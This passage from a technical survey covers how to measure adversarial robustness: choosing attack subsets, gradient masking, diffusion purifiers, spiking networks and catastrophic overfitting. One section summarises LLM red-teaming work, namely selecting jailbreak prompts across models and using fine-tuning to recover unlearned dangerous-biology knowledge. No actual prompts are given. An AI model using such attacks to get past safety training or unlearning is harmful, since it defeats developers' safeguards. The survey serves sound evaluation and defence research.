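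A pair of attacks did slightly better than AutoAttack. One is the paper's own method, PMA, which maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the right class. Unlike cross-entropy, this difference is positive only when the model is wrong. The other is a version of Auto-PGD that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The pair came within 0.08 points of the 17-attack pool on nine classifiers and within 0.84 points on Mixing.

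Xie and colleagues picked the pair from its results on these CIFAR-10 models, so the close match could be partly luck. They then tested the pair on 19 classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one, by 0.02 to 0.09 points, in about a quarter of the running time. This is good evidence that the pair can replace AutoAttack on such models, but the tests don't measure how much weaker the pair is than the full pool of attacks on them.

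A pool of well-known attacks may be a poor sample of possible attacks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split eight known attacks into components and recombined them. Four loss functions, four optimisers, three ways of weighting the pixels, three distance measures and two optional steps give $4\times4\times3\times3\times2\times2 = 576$ attacks, 568 of them new.

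An experiment on MNIST compared how large a change each attack needed to bring a classifier's accuracy below 1%. When the change was measured by Euclidean distance, the best new attack needed half as much as the best well-known attack. When it was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the best new attack needed only 8% less. The well-known attacks were therefore close to the pool's best under the per-pixel measure but far from it under Euclidean distance.

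None of the 576 attacks was best at every size of change, so Sheatsley and colleagues used the best attack at each size as their reference, which they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. This reference still understates what the attacks can do together, because it picks one attack for the whole test set at each size instead of the best attack for each image.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and a smaller selection on four ImageNet classifiers. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For each image, they used the smallest successful change found by any attack as the reference, then scored each attack by how close it came to this reference over all sizes of change. No attack scored 100%, which suggests that a combination would beat any single attack.

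An attack's code mattered as much as its method. When the attacker's limit was on the total change to all pixels, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. By default, the ART version starts five times from different points and uses up its passes before trying smaller changes. Two evaluators who both report using Auto-PGD may therefore have run attacks of very different strength, so a description of a subset needs to include the code and settings.

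### Choosing attacks under a budget

*Adversarial Frontiers* extends the AttackBench score from single attacks to subsets, and tests the chosen subsets on models that weren't used to choose them. Its pool contains seven attacks that search for the smallest change that fools a classifier, though not all handle every distance measure. The paper also runs variants that start from random points or target one of the nine most likely wrong classes.

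For each image, the smallest change found by anything in the pool is the pool's best result. If we plot the share of images that the model still gets right against the size of the allowed change, stronger attacks leave less area under the curve. The optimality index of a subset $A$ is

$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_P},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the accuracy on unmodified images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the size of change at which the pool has broken every image. Suppose $\rho_0$ is 0.90, $\varepsilon_0$ is 1, and the areas are 0.33 for the subset and 0.30 for the pool. The index is then $0.57/0.60$, or 95%, and the subset's robust accuracy is on average 3 points too high compared with the pool's. An index of 99.6% would correspond to an average error of 0.24 points.

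A greedy procedure chooses the subset. It starts with no attacks and considers giving any attack more passes, in steps of 100 up to 1,000. At each stage it makes the change that most improves the average index per extra pass, and it stops when it reaches the budget or finds no improvement. The researchers saved the subsets at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each contains the one before, so an evaluator can start with the 4,000-pass subset and extend the same run later.

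The index has diminishing returns because it counts only the smallest change found for each image, so an attack adds less when others have already found small changes. However, the 63% guarantee for greedy choices doesn't directly apply, because it assumes that every addition takes the same amount of computation. Here the amounts differ, and some additions are allowed only after others. *Adversarial Frontiers* presents the procedure as a heuristic and relies on the measured results, which are far better than 63%.

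An attack that performs very well alone can add nothing to a subset. The DDN attack ranked first in AttackBench on both datasets for Euclidean distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* included DDN in its pool, but the greedy procedure didn't select it for the Euclidean subsets at any of the three budgets, presumably because other attacks found similarly small changes to the same images.

The researchers tested 30 robust classifiers on 1,000 images each, using 17 to choose the subsets and holding out the other 13. The average index on the held-out models was always within 0.4 points of the average on the first 17. At 12,000 passes, the held-out average was 98.9% when the limit was on the total change, and 99.6% when it was on either the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any pixel.

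They also compared the subsets with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack tests one size of change at a time, so they ran it at about ten sizes and joined the results to estimate its index. The table gives the comparison at 12,000 passes, with robust accuracy measured at the standard size for each distance.

| What the attacker's limit restricts | Models on which the subset's index is at least as high | Models on which the subset's robust accuracy is at least as low | Average difference in robust accuracy |
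|---|---|---|---|
| Total change to all pixels | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Euclidean distance | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Largest change to any pixel | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack does best when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, the most common threat model in this research. It does worse when the limit is on Euclidean distance. For example, one held-out ImageNet classifier had 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the chosen subset, so AutoAttack overestimated its worst-case robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points. An evaluator who knew only AutoAttack's record on the usual threat model would not have expected such a large error.

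The subset and AutoAttack didn't use equal compute. AutoAttack needed between about 200 and 7,000 passes per image on the held-out models, depending on how many images it broke early. With Euclidean distance, however, the subset's advantage doesn't depend on the larger number of passes, because 4,000 were enough to bring robust accuracy as low as AutoAttack did, or lower, on all 13 models.

### What the held-out test leaves open

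The index compares a subset with the best result in the pool, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. With a limit on the largest pixel change, AutoAttack, which was outside the pool, reduced another held-out ImageNet classifier to 32.2% robust accuracy. The chosen subset reduced it only to 33.1%, even though its index was 99.4%, so it missed failures on at least nine of the 1,000 images. Because the index averages over all sizes of change, it can be very close to 100% while the error at the size of interest is several times larger than the average.

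A shared weakness among the attacks would be harder to detect. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, so a model with useless gradients could defeat them all. The pool's best result would then be poor, and a subset that did equally badly would score 100%. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that the pool doesn't faithfully test models that hide their gradients or have non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack includes Square, which uses no gradients, partly to guard against this problem. Adding such an attack to the pool would make the weakness visible in the index.

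The held-out models also resemble the models used for the choice. All 30 are image classifiers trained on attacked images, and the researchers split them at random within each dataset. Six of the 13 held-out classifiers come from the same paper and use the same dataset as a classifier in the other group. The small difference of 0.4 points is good evidence that the subsets will work on another classifier of this kind, but a random split cannot test how they would work on a kind of model that appears in neither group.

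Holding out whole families of models would be a harder test. An evaluator could choose the attacks using convolutional networks and test them on vision transformers, or leave out every model from one research group at a time. If the subset were still nearly as strong as the full set of attacks, the evaluator would have more reason to trust it on a new design.

### Choosing prompts for chatbots

Chatbot evaluators can choose individual prompts in a similar way. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran existing jailbreak methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts. They then selected prompts by how many of the four models each one broke, and tested the selected prompts on ten other models. The table compares three ways of selecting single-turn prompts.

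| Selection | Average success rate of the prompts (%) | Requests broken by at least one prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| Most successful prompts overall | 81.8 | 66.9 |
| Most successful prompts for each request | 73.3 | 85.4 |

Selecting the most successful prompts raised the average success rate by almost 29 points but hardly changed the share of requests that the attacker could get answered, which is what matters for a worst-case estimate. Those prompts concentrated on the easier requests and left out 22.5% of requests. Choosing prompts for each request in turn gave a lower average success rate but got far more requests answered.

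The results show that success on a few models helps to predict success on others, including models from families that Zhang and colleagues did not use to select the prompts. They do not show how much stronger an attack would be if someone tuned it to each new model. Because the selected prompts are fixed, the evaluator gives up that extra strength but needs less computation and gives every model the same test.

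### Tampering with a language model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether attacks on a model's internals can show how it would fare against prompts nobody has tried yet. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of dangerous biology. They took eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65.

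They ran 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt: GCG, two other automatic searches for token strings, a method in which a language model writes the attack, and a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or training it a little further. Success meant raising the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the knowledge that the unlearning was supposed to remove.

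Fine-tuning attacks, which here meant further training on biology papers, did the most damage. Che and colleagues used two versions, one that updates all the weights and one that trains a small add-on. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tried an undisclosed prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the authors connected with the institute had seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

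None of the image studies uses a subset this way. Someone who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model, so fine-tuning is not in their full set of attacks, and its success can exceed their worst case. Che and colleagues want this, because an attack that always did more damage than any prompt would give an upper estimate to set beside the usual lower bound. But there is no proof that fine-tuning always does more damage than every prompt, and in the five exceptions it didn't.

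The upper estimate can also be very loose. The unlearning method that scored best overall reduced the model's WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.26. The best prompt attack raised it only to 0.28, while the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. If users can reach the model only through prompts, the worst case could be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.66, or higher if an untried prompt works better than the tampering attack. If users can download the weights, they can also tamper with the model, so 0.66 is a lower bound on the worst case.

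In a smaller experiment on harmful requests, fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of nine models. The exception was a model that its developer had trained to comply with every request. But fine-tuning did not generally do better than Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack. The upper estimate was therefore unreliable once the attacker had an option that the five prompt attacks did not include.

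### Why correlation does not bound the worst case

Che and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the 11 attacks' results on the 65 models. This method finds a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three components explained 89% of the variation. The five prompt attacks were closely related, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. For several reasons, this doesn't mean that three well-chosen attacks could stand in for all 11.

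Correlation ignores the size of an effect. Suppose one attack raises three models' scores by 1, 2 and 3 points, and another raises them by 10, 20 and 30. The two attacks are perfectly correlated, but an evaluator who ran only the weaker one would report a tenth of the increase. Principal component analysis has the same limitation because it begins by subtracting each attack's average. An attack that raised every model's score by 30 points would contribute nothing to the variation, even if it were the strongest in the pool.

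Rare successes also contribute little to the total variation. If ten attacks have gains with a standard deviation of 15 points across the 65 models, and an eleventh gains 40 points on one model and nothing on the rest, the eleventh accounts for only about 1% of the total variation. It could easily fall within the 11% that the three components leave out, even though omitting it would be a serious mistake for the one model it breaks.

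Two attacks can have the same success rate on every model and break different inputs, as A1 and A2 do in the five-input example. Their success rates would then be perfectly correlated, but dropping either attack would lower the proxy loss.

Che and colleagues tested how well sets of three attacks predicted the best prompt attack's success, each time on an unlearning method they had held out. The five most accurate sets explained 59% to 82% of the variation, and every one included at least one tampering attack. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of many sets and some of the predictors were prompt attacks that also counted toward the maximum being predicted. Even an accurate prediction of this kind isn't an upper bound, because the best prompt attack may succeed more often than predicted on some models.

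The predictions also weakened when the task changed. Success at tampering on WMDP-Bio poorly predicted how a model would do on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, after controlling for the model's ordinary WMDP-Bio score. Only the results from deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text remained somewhat informative.

Nearly all of the 65 models are snapshots from eight training runs, and all of them, like the nine in the smaller experiment, descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A result on 64 of the 65 is therefore closer to a result on eight unlearning methods applied to one model than to one on 64 independent models. Che and colleagues held out an attack that was new to most of the models, which the image studies did not do, but they had no unseen base model to test it on.

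## Why the same attacks can fail on a different class of model

A subset of attacks that does well on held-out models may do badly on another class of model, because every attack relies on features of the model it attacks. On a model without those features, the attack can miss nearly every failure.

In the example with five inputs and four attacks, A1, A2 and A4 together broke inputs 1 to 4, as many as the whole pool did. If nothing breaks input 5, the true loss is 0.8 and the three attacks measure it exactly. Suppose a second model gives the same results, except that A3 breaks input 5. Its true loss is 1.0, but A1, A2 and A4 still give 0.8. An evaluator who runs only those three attacks gets identical results for both models and can't tell that the gap between the estimate and the true loss has grown from zero to 0.2.

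The gap can grow much larger if several attacks rely on the same feature of the model. Suppose A1 and A2 both follow gradients, and a third model has the same breakable inputs as the first but useless gradients. Only A4 still works, so the measured loss falls to 0.2 and the third model looks far more robust than the first.

### What gradient search relies on

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack to failures that exist. Xia and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of a search that stops too early. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences whose design causes gradient masking and developed attacks that get around each cause.

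One cause is a step in the model whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value between 0 and 1 with a row of digits that fills with 1s from the left. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel leaves every digit the same, so the gradient is zero. A change of 0.03, which the threat model allowed, raises the pixel to 0.71 and changes the seventh digit to 1.

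An earlier attack, built for encoded images, left a CIFAR-10 classifier with this defence at 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by using the real encoding in the forward pass but computing the gradient as if each jump were a gradual ramp. They found that using a smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes works far less well, presumably because the attack then targets a different model from the one it has to fool.

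Long computations cause a different problem because their gradient is a product of one factor per step. If each of 1,000 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about $10^{-46}$ of it remains, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If each step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows by a factor of about $10^{41}$ and overflows. PixelDefend has this problem because it adjusts an image over many steps to make it more typical of the training data before classifying it.

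Randomness makes the gradient unreliable even when it is easy to compute. If a defence randomly resizes each image, one gradient describes only one random version of the model. Suppose the average loss rises with a pixel's value at a slope of 0.1, and randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient. A single gradient then has the right sign 54% of the time, while the average of 100 gradients has the right sign 84% of the time. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation (EOT). Earlier tests of one defence, which randomly switches off neurons, used only attacks that took a single step along a single gradient. By averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical error, Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

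An attack can also have perfect gradients for the wrong target. Some systems add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and pass the detector. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that uses PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is. With a threshold that flagged 1% of natural images, it caught 99.7% of images from an attack that ignored it. They then minimised

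$$J(x) + \lambda\, q(x),$$

where $J$ is the right class's score minus the strongest wrong class's score, $q$ is higher for less probable images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The same detector caught none of the new images, which PixelCNN rated as more probable than the natural ones.

Evaluators make a similar mistake when they compute an attack on one model and use the result to test another. Such transferred attacks are convenient when the tested model has no usable gradient, but they succeed only if the two models have similar weaknesses.

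### The 2018 retests

Uesato and colleagues tested these ideas on four published defences and one network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). For each, they ran an attack like the one in the original evaluation and then tried another. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255 on ImageNet and up to 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Original attack | Accuracy (%) | New attack | Accuracy (%) |
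|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | Transferred from the undefended classifier | 15 | Gradient-free | 0 |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Transferred from the undefended classifier | 75 | Gradient-free | 10 |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Computed on 21 fixed resizing patterns | 36 | Gradient search averaged over the randomness | about 1 |
| Denoiser (ImageNet) | Transferred from the undefended classifier | 75 | Gradient search on the whole system | 0 |
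| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Gradient search | 47 | Gradient-free | 51 |

The gradient-free attack, SPSA, needs only the model's outputs. It picks a random direction $v$ that moves every pixel value slightly up or down, compares $J$ on the two sides of the current image, and estimates the slope as

$$g = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v.$$

It averages this over many directions before each step. Because $\delta$ is a finite distance, the estimate can detect a change beyond a flat stretch where the gradient is zero.

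SPSA's own weakness is that it needs a lot of computation. With 256 directions per step, it only reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 29%, and reaching 0% took 8,192 directions. Because of this, Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend on only 100 images, so sampling error alone means its accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. They also noted that a search using more computation might find further failures. Athalye and colleagues, however, measured 9% accuracy on the whole test set by ignoring PixelDefend's adjustments when computing the gradient, which works because the adjusted image looks much like the original.

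An existing kind of attack was enough against the denoiser, the image-cleaning defence whose gap was exactly 0.75, because it is an ordinary neural network and gradients pass through it. The original evaluation computed its attacks on the classifier alone. The defence also won a 2017 competition in which attackers did not know which defence they faced. Its 75% accuracy is a reasonable result under that threat model, but it is almost no evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who can inspect the whole system.

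On the adversarially trained network, SPSA succeeded where gradient search had failed on only two of the 1,000 images tested (0.2%). Both attacks could still have missed the same failures, and Uesato and colleagues called the evidence far from conclusive. AutoAttack later took a few more points off the accuracy of similar classifiers, but this drop is small compared with the 65 and 75 points for PixelDefend and the denoiser.

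Which attack is strongest also changes from one model to another. Against PixelDefend, SPSA was much stronger than the original attack, but against the adversarially trained network it was four points weaker than gradient search. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the strongest attack on one class of model will be strongest on another.

Uesato and colleagues predicted from each model's design whether the original attack would find failures if they existed. Every prediction held, but the researchers had chosen the cases to illustrate their argument. Athalye and colleagues studied a less selective sample of nine papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. Each paper claimed, without proving it, that its model was robust against attackers who knew everything about the model except its random draws. Seven of the models relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced six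 of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh, Defense-GAN, to 55%. The other two models used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed robustness. So when a familiar attack fails on an unfamiliar model, the failure alone does not prove that the model's gradients are masked, because the model may be robust.

### Purifying images with diffusion models

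A diffusion model generates pictures by starting with noise and gradually removing it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image to mask the attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, one version kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best classifier of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data.

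DiffPure's randomness and long computation make its gradients hard to obtain. Nie and colleagues averaged 20 gradients per step to deal with the randomness. They also tried a version with much less random denoising, which was slightly more accurate on unmodified images but only 39.9% accurate under attack. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the model. The same result would also appear if randomness mainly prevented the attack from finding failures, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues for this second explanation. It concludes that these defences depend on randomness to evade effective attacks and cannot remove the attacker's changes.

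Computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that retraces the process. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. An alternative, checkpointing, stores only the partly denoised images and recomputes the other intermediate results when the gradient calculation needs them.

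*ADBM* (2024) combined checkpointing with more averaging and more attack steps. It reports a robust accuracy for DiffPure of 71.3% in the original evaluation, 51.1% under the best practice of 2023, and 45.8% under the ADBM attack.

Checkpointing code can also be wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report in *DiffBreak* that every earlier implementation they examined had faults. In some, rounding could make the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the denoising itself. With corrected gradients and only ten attack steps, they measured a robust accuracy of 48.0% for DiffPure, where an earlier team had reported 62.1%. Both tests evaluated each attacked image after one random purification.

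Kassis and colleagues then purified each image ten times and counted it as lost if the classifier was wrong even once, which lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 17.2%. This rule gives the attacker ten tries instead of one, so the fall from 71% to 17% is not purely a correction of the original figure. When a majority vote over ten purifications decided the label, robust accuracy was 39.5%.

The majority-vote tests also show that an attack can be weaker against a new class of model. The shortcut that ignores an image-cleaning step when computing the gradient had completely broken JPEG compression, but DiffPure kept 72.3% accuracy against it, 33 points more than against the exact gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much each defense changes the image. JPEG leaves most images nearly unchanged, so ignoring it does little harm to the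 gradient, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to unattacked images.

Researchers disagree about whether purification needs a special attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all the random purifications can mislead the search, so they concentrate their attack on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reran DiffHammer with corrected gradients. When any error in ten purifications counted as a failure, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 10.2%, from the 22.7% reported in the original paper. But ordinary averaging did about as well once its gradients were also corrected. Under majority vote, DiffHammer beat averaging by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure, and was almost nine points weaker than averaging on another purifier, GDMP.

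The largest correction concerns MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from noise and uses the attacked image only to steer the process. The attacker's changes can therefore affect the result only through this steering, which the original evaluation left out of the gradient. The reported robust accuracy was 92.7%. Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% when the label was set by majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.7% when a single error among the 128 counted as a successful attack. The majority-vote figure is the fairer comparison because one unlucky purification cannot make an attack succeed.

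Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure to about 3% on CIFAR-10 even under majority vote, but it replaces the limit on each pixel with a measure of visual similarity. This result therefore shows that DiffPure is weak under a different threat model and does not correct the 39.5% figure. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack and a much better result for its own purifier. *TARO* also tests its purifier on images computed against one of the standard ones, but this adds little because the denoiser from 2017 also resisted transferred images.

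### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that shows a classifier several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves the earlier ones unaffected. The paper reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training.

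A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the resulting scores across the layers. The released code uses the third-highest result for each class. This stops one badly fooled layer from deciding the answer. It also makes gradient search harder, because a small change to the image can alter which layer supplies the third-highest score.

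In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code. The larger models behind the 72% figure were not public, so the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison starts from 61.8%. The table gives average accuracy on 100 test images over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
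| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Gradient search on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a tuned version of Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain gradient search beat AutoAttack here, although AutoAttack usually does better on adversarially trained classifiers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the large number of steps helped the search work despite the randomness. The biggest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy that replaced CrossMax with a simple average, then testing the resulting images on the real defence. Transferred attacks had made the denoiser look much more robust than it was, but this copy differed from its target almost only in the step that hid the gradients.

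Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to trust their result. When they changed an image to make the model assign it to a particular class, the changes often looked like that class to a person. They hypothesised that a model with this property would also be robust. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some of the changes were recognisable, but the defence still failed on most attacked images.

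The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced this to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8-step limit from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the changes reached about 31 steps after four rounds and could reach 160. The evaluators acknowledged the mistake, and the table uses figures from their corrected version.

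Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of its network. This doesn't contradict the corrected 13.6%, which is for a different model, and it is still well below 48%.

Fort also objects that some successful attacks change what an image shows, as with the CIFAR-10 horse that people no longer recognised. At a lecture, Fort showed two successfully attacked images and a short list of possible classes. The audience agreed with the model, seeing a road in place of a house and a mountain in place of the sea. But for this objection to bring the accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 14% back up to 48%, the attacks would need to have changed what about 34 of the 100 test images show. Two selected examples are not enough evidence that they did.

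### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks imitate the brain by using neurons that either fire a pulse or do not. A neuron that fires when its input reaches 1 produces the same output for inputs of 0.7 and 0.9, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The traffic-sign classifiers with neurons limited to +1 and −1 had the same problem, and gradient search found none of their failures.

Developers train spiking networks by replacing the slope of the jump in a neuron's output at its threshold with the slope of a smooth curve, called a surrogate gradient. An attacker can do the same, but has to choose a curve. If the threshold is 1, a curve that slopes only within 0.2 of it gives a nonzero gradient at an input of 0.9 but not at 0.7. A wider curve gives a nonzero gradient at both but describes the jump less accurately. The gradient can also shrink with depth. If the slope is 0.2 in each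 of eight layers, the gradient shrinks to less than three millionths of its original size.

Researchers usually attacked with the same curve the developers had used in training. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) warned that a poor gradient estimate makes a network look robust, and tried several surrogate curves. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) reports that a single-step attack with the training curve left one earlier defence at 45.0% accuracy and the paper's own at 53.6%. Changing the curve's shape produced stronger attacks. The paper adds that attacking with the training curve had led earlier researchers to conclude wrongly that spiking networks were more robust than ordinary ones.

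*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) tries several curves on each image until one succeeds. Each curve counts as a separate attack in the proxy loss.

A fixed list of curves may still leave out the one that a particular network needs. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the curve's sharpness during the attack and use a version of projected gradient descent that changes its step size to account for imprecise gradients. Their attack succeeded substantially more often than earlier ones across several training methods, network designs and neuron types. They concluded that earlier tests had significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

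## Models trained or tuned against the attacks used to test them

Researchers attacked spiking networks with the same curve that had been used to train them. This kind of reuse can widen the gap between measured and worst-case loss, whatever the model's design. When developers train or choose a model to do well against certain attacks, they favour robust models, but they also favour models whose failures those attacks miss, and the test results look the same for both.

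### How a low proxy loss can hide a large gap

Rearranging the definition of the gap gives

$$\hat{L}_A(m) = L(m) - \text{gap}_A(m).$$

Training can lower the loss measured on a subset of attacks either by lowering the true worst-case loss or by widening the gap between the two. Raghunathan and colleagues raise this as a problem for adversarial training, in which developers attack each batch of training inputs and adjust the model to reduce its loss on the attacked inputs. This minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can favour models where the bound is loose and therefore misleadingly low. A certified bound equals the true loss plus some slack, so looseness raises it and training tends to avoid models where it is loose. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore trained their MNIST network, which has a proved error limit of 35%, to lower a certified bound.

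Choosing among finished models has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model. Their true losses average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the gaps between their true and proxy losses average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the true losses and gaps are normally distributed and independent, the version with the lowest proxy loss will on average have a proxy loss of 0.275, a true loss of 0.455 and a gap of 0.18. Its proxy loss is 0.125 below the average version's, but its true loss is only 0.045 below, so almost two thirds of the apparent improvement comes from its larger gap.

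Testing on new images would not correct this error, because the same attacks would miss the same kinds of failure. The developer needs attacks that were not used to make the choice.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest experiments use image classifiers. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent is slow, because every update needs a multi-step attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single full-sized step instead:

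$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(m(x), y)\right).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) step would land on the worst corner of the attack set if the loss were linear throughout it. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used FGSM to train a CIFAR-10 classifier in 12 minutes, against 69 minutes for multi-step training. Under a 50-step attack with ten random restarts, the multi-step classifier was 50.7% accurate and the FGSM classifier was 0.00% accurate. FGSM training makes a classifier fairly robust at first, but the robustness can vanish within one or two epochs (passes through the training images), a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting.

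*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measured accuracy on test images under both kinds of attack during one such collapse. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the single-step training attack (%) | 43.5 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy under a multi-step attack (%) | 40.1 | 0.0 |
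| Gap for the single-step attack (points) | at least 3.4 | 86.7 |

A developer who measured robust accuracy only under the training attack would have seen it double. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the model as overfitted to the attack. The paper shows that accuracy under FGSM jumps on test images too, so the increase cannot be explained by ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training images and badly on new ones. The same collapse occurred with a different single-step attack.

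Testing with a few more steps than the training attack used may not reveal catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a classifier's weights every 100 batches during training against FGSM, a one-step attack. Between two saved versions, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. Under a three-step attack, accuracy rose to 86%. Each of those three steps changed a colour value by only 2, so the attack could move it at most 6 from its starting point, short of the full distance of 8.

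### What causes the collapse

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples lacked variety. FGSM changes each colour value by the full amount or not at all, so the model never trains on intermediate changes. Starting FGSM from a random point during training raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 0.00% to 44.01%, which seemed to support their suspicion.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by training with a multi-step attack whose results they pushed to the corners of the attack set. Training again included no intermediate changes, but the model reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary multi-step training, so variety cannot be the main reason random starts help. They argue that a random start helps by making the average change smaller, which keeps the single step's linear approximation accurate. With early stopping, using a step of 7 instead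 of 8 and no randomness worked about as well as a random start (45.4% against 45.6%). Random starts also stopped working once the attacker's limit rose to 10, where robust accuracy was 0%.

Their explanation is that the loss around each image stops being close to linear. They measure this with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 for unrelated gradients. The cosine drops sharply at the collapse, and the single step then no longer finds the inputs the model gets wrong. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the result as a distorted decision boundary, where the model is right at the largest allowed change but wrong at smaller ones. The example network with two ReLU neurons shows the same pattern.

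Later papers describe other aspects of the collapse:

- Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, blame very small gradient values, which FGSM turns into full-sized changes, and set them to zero.
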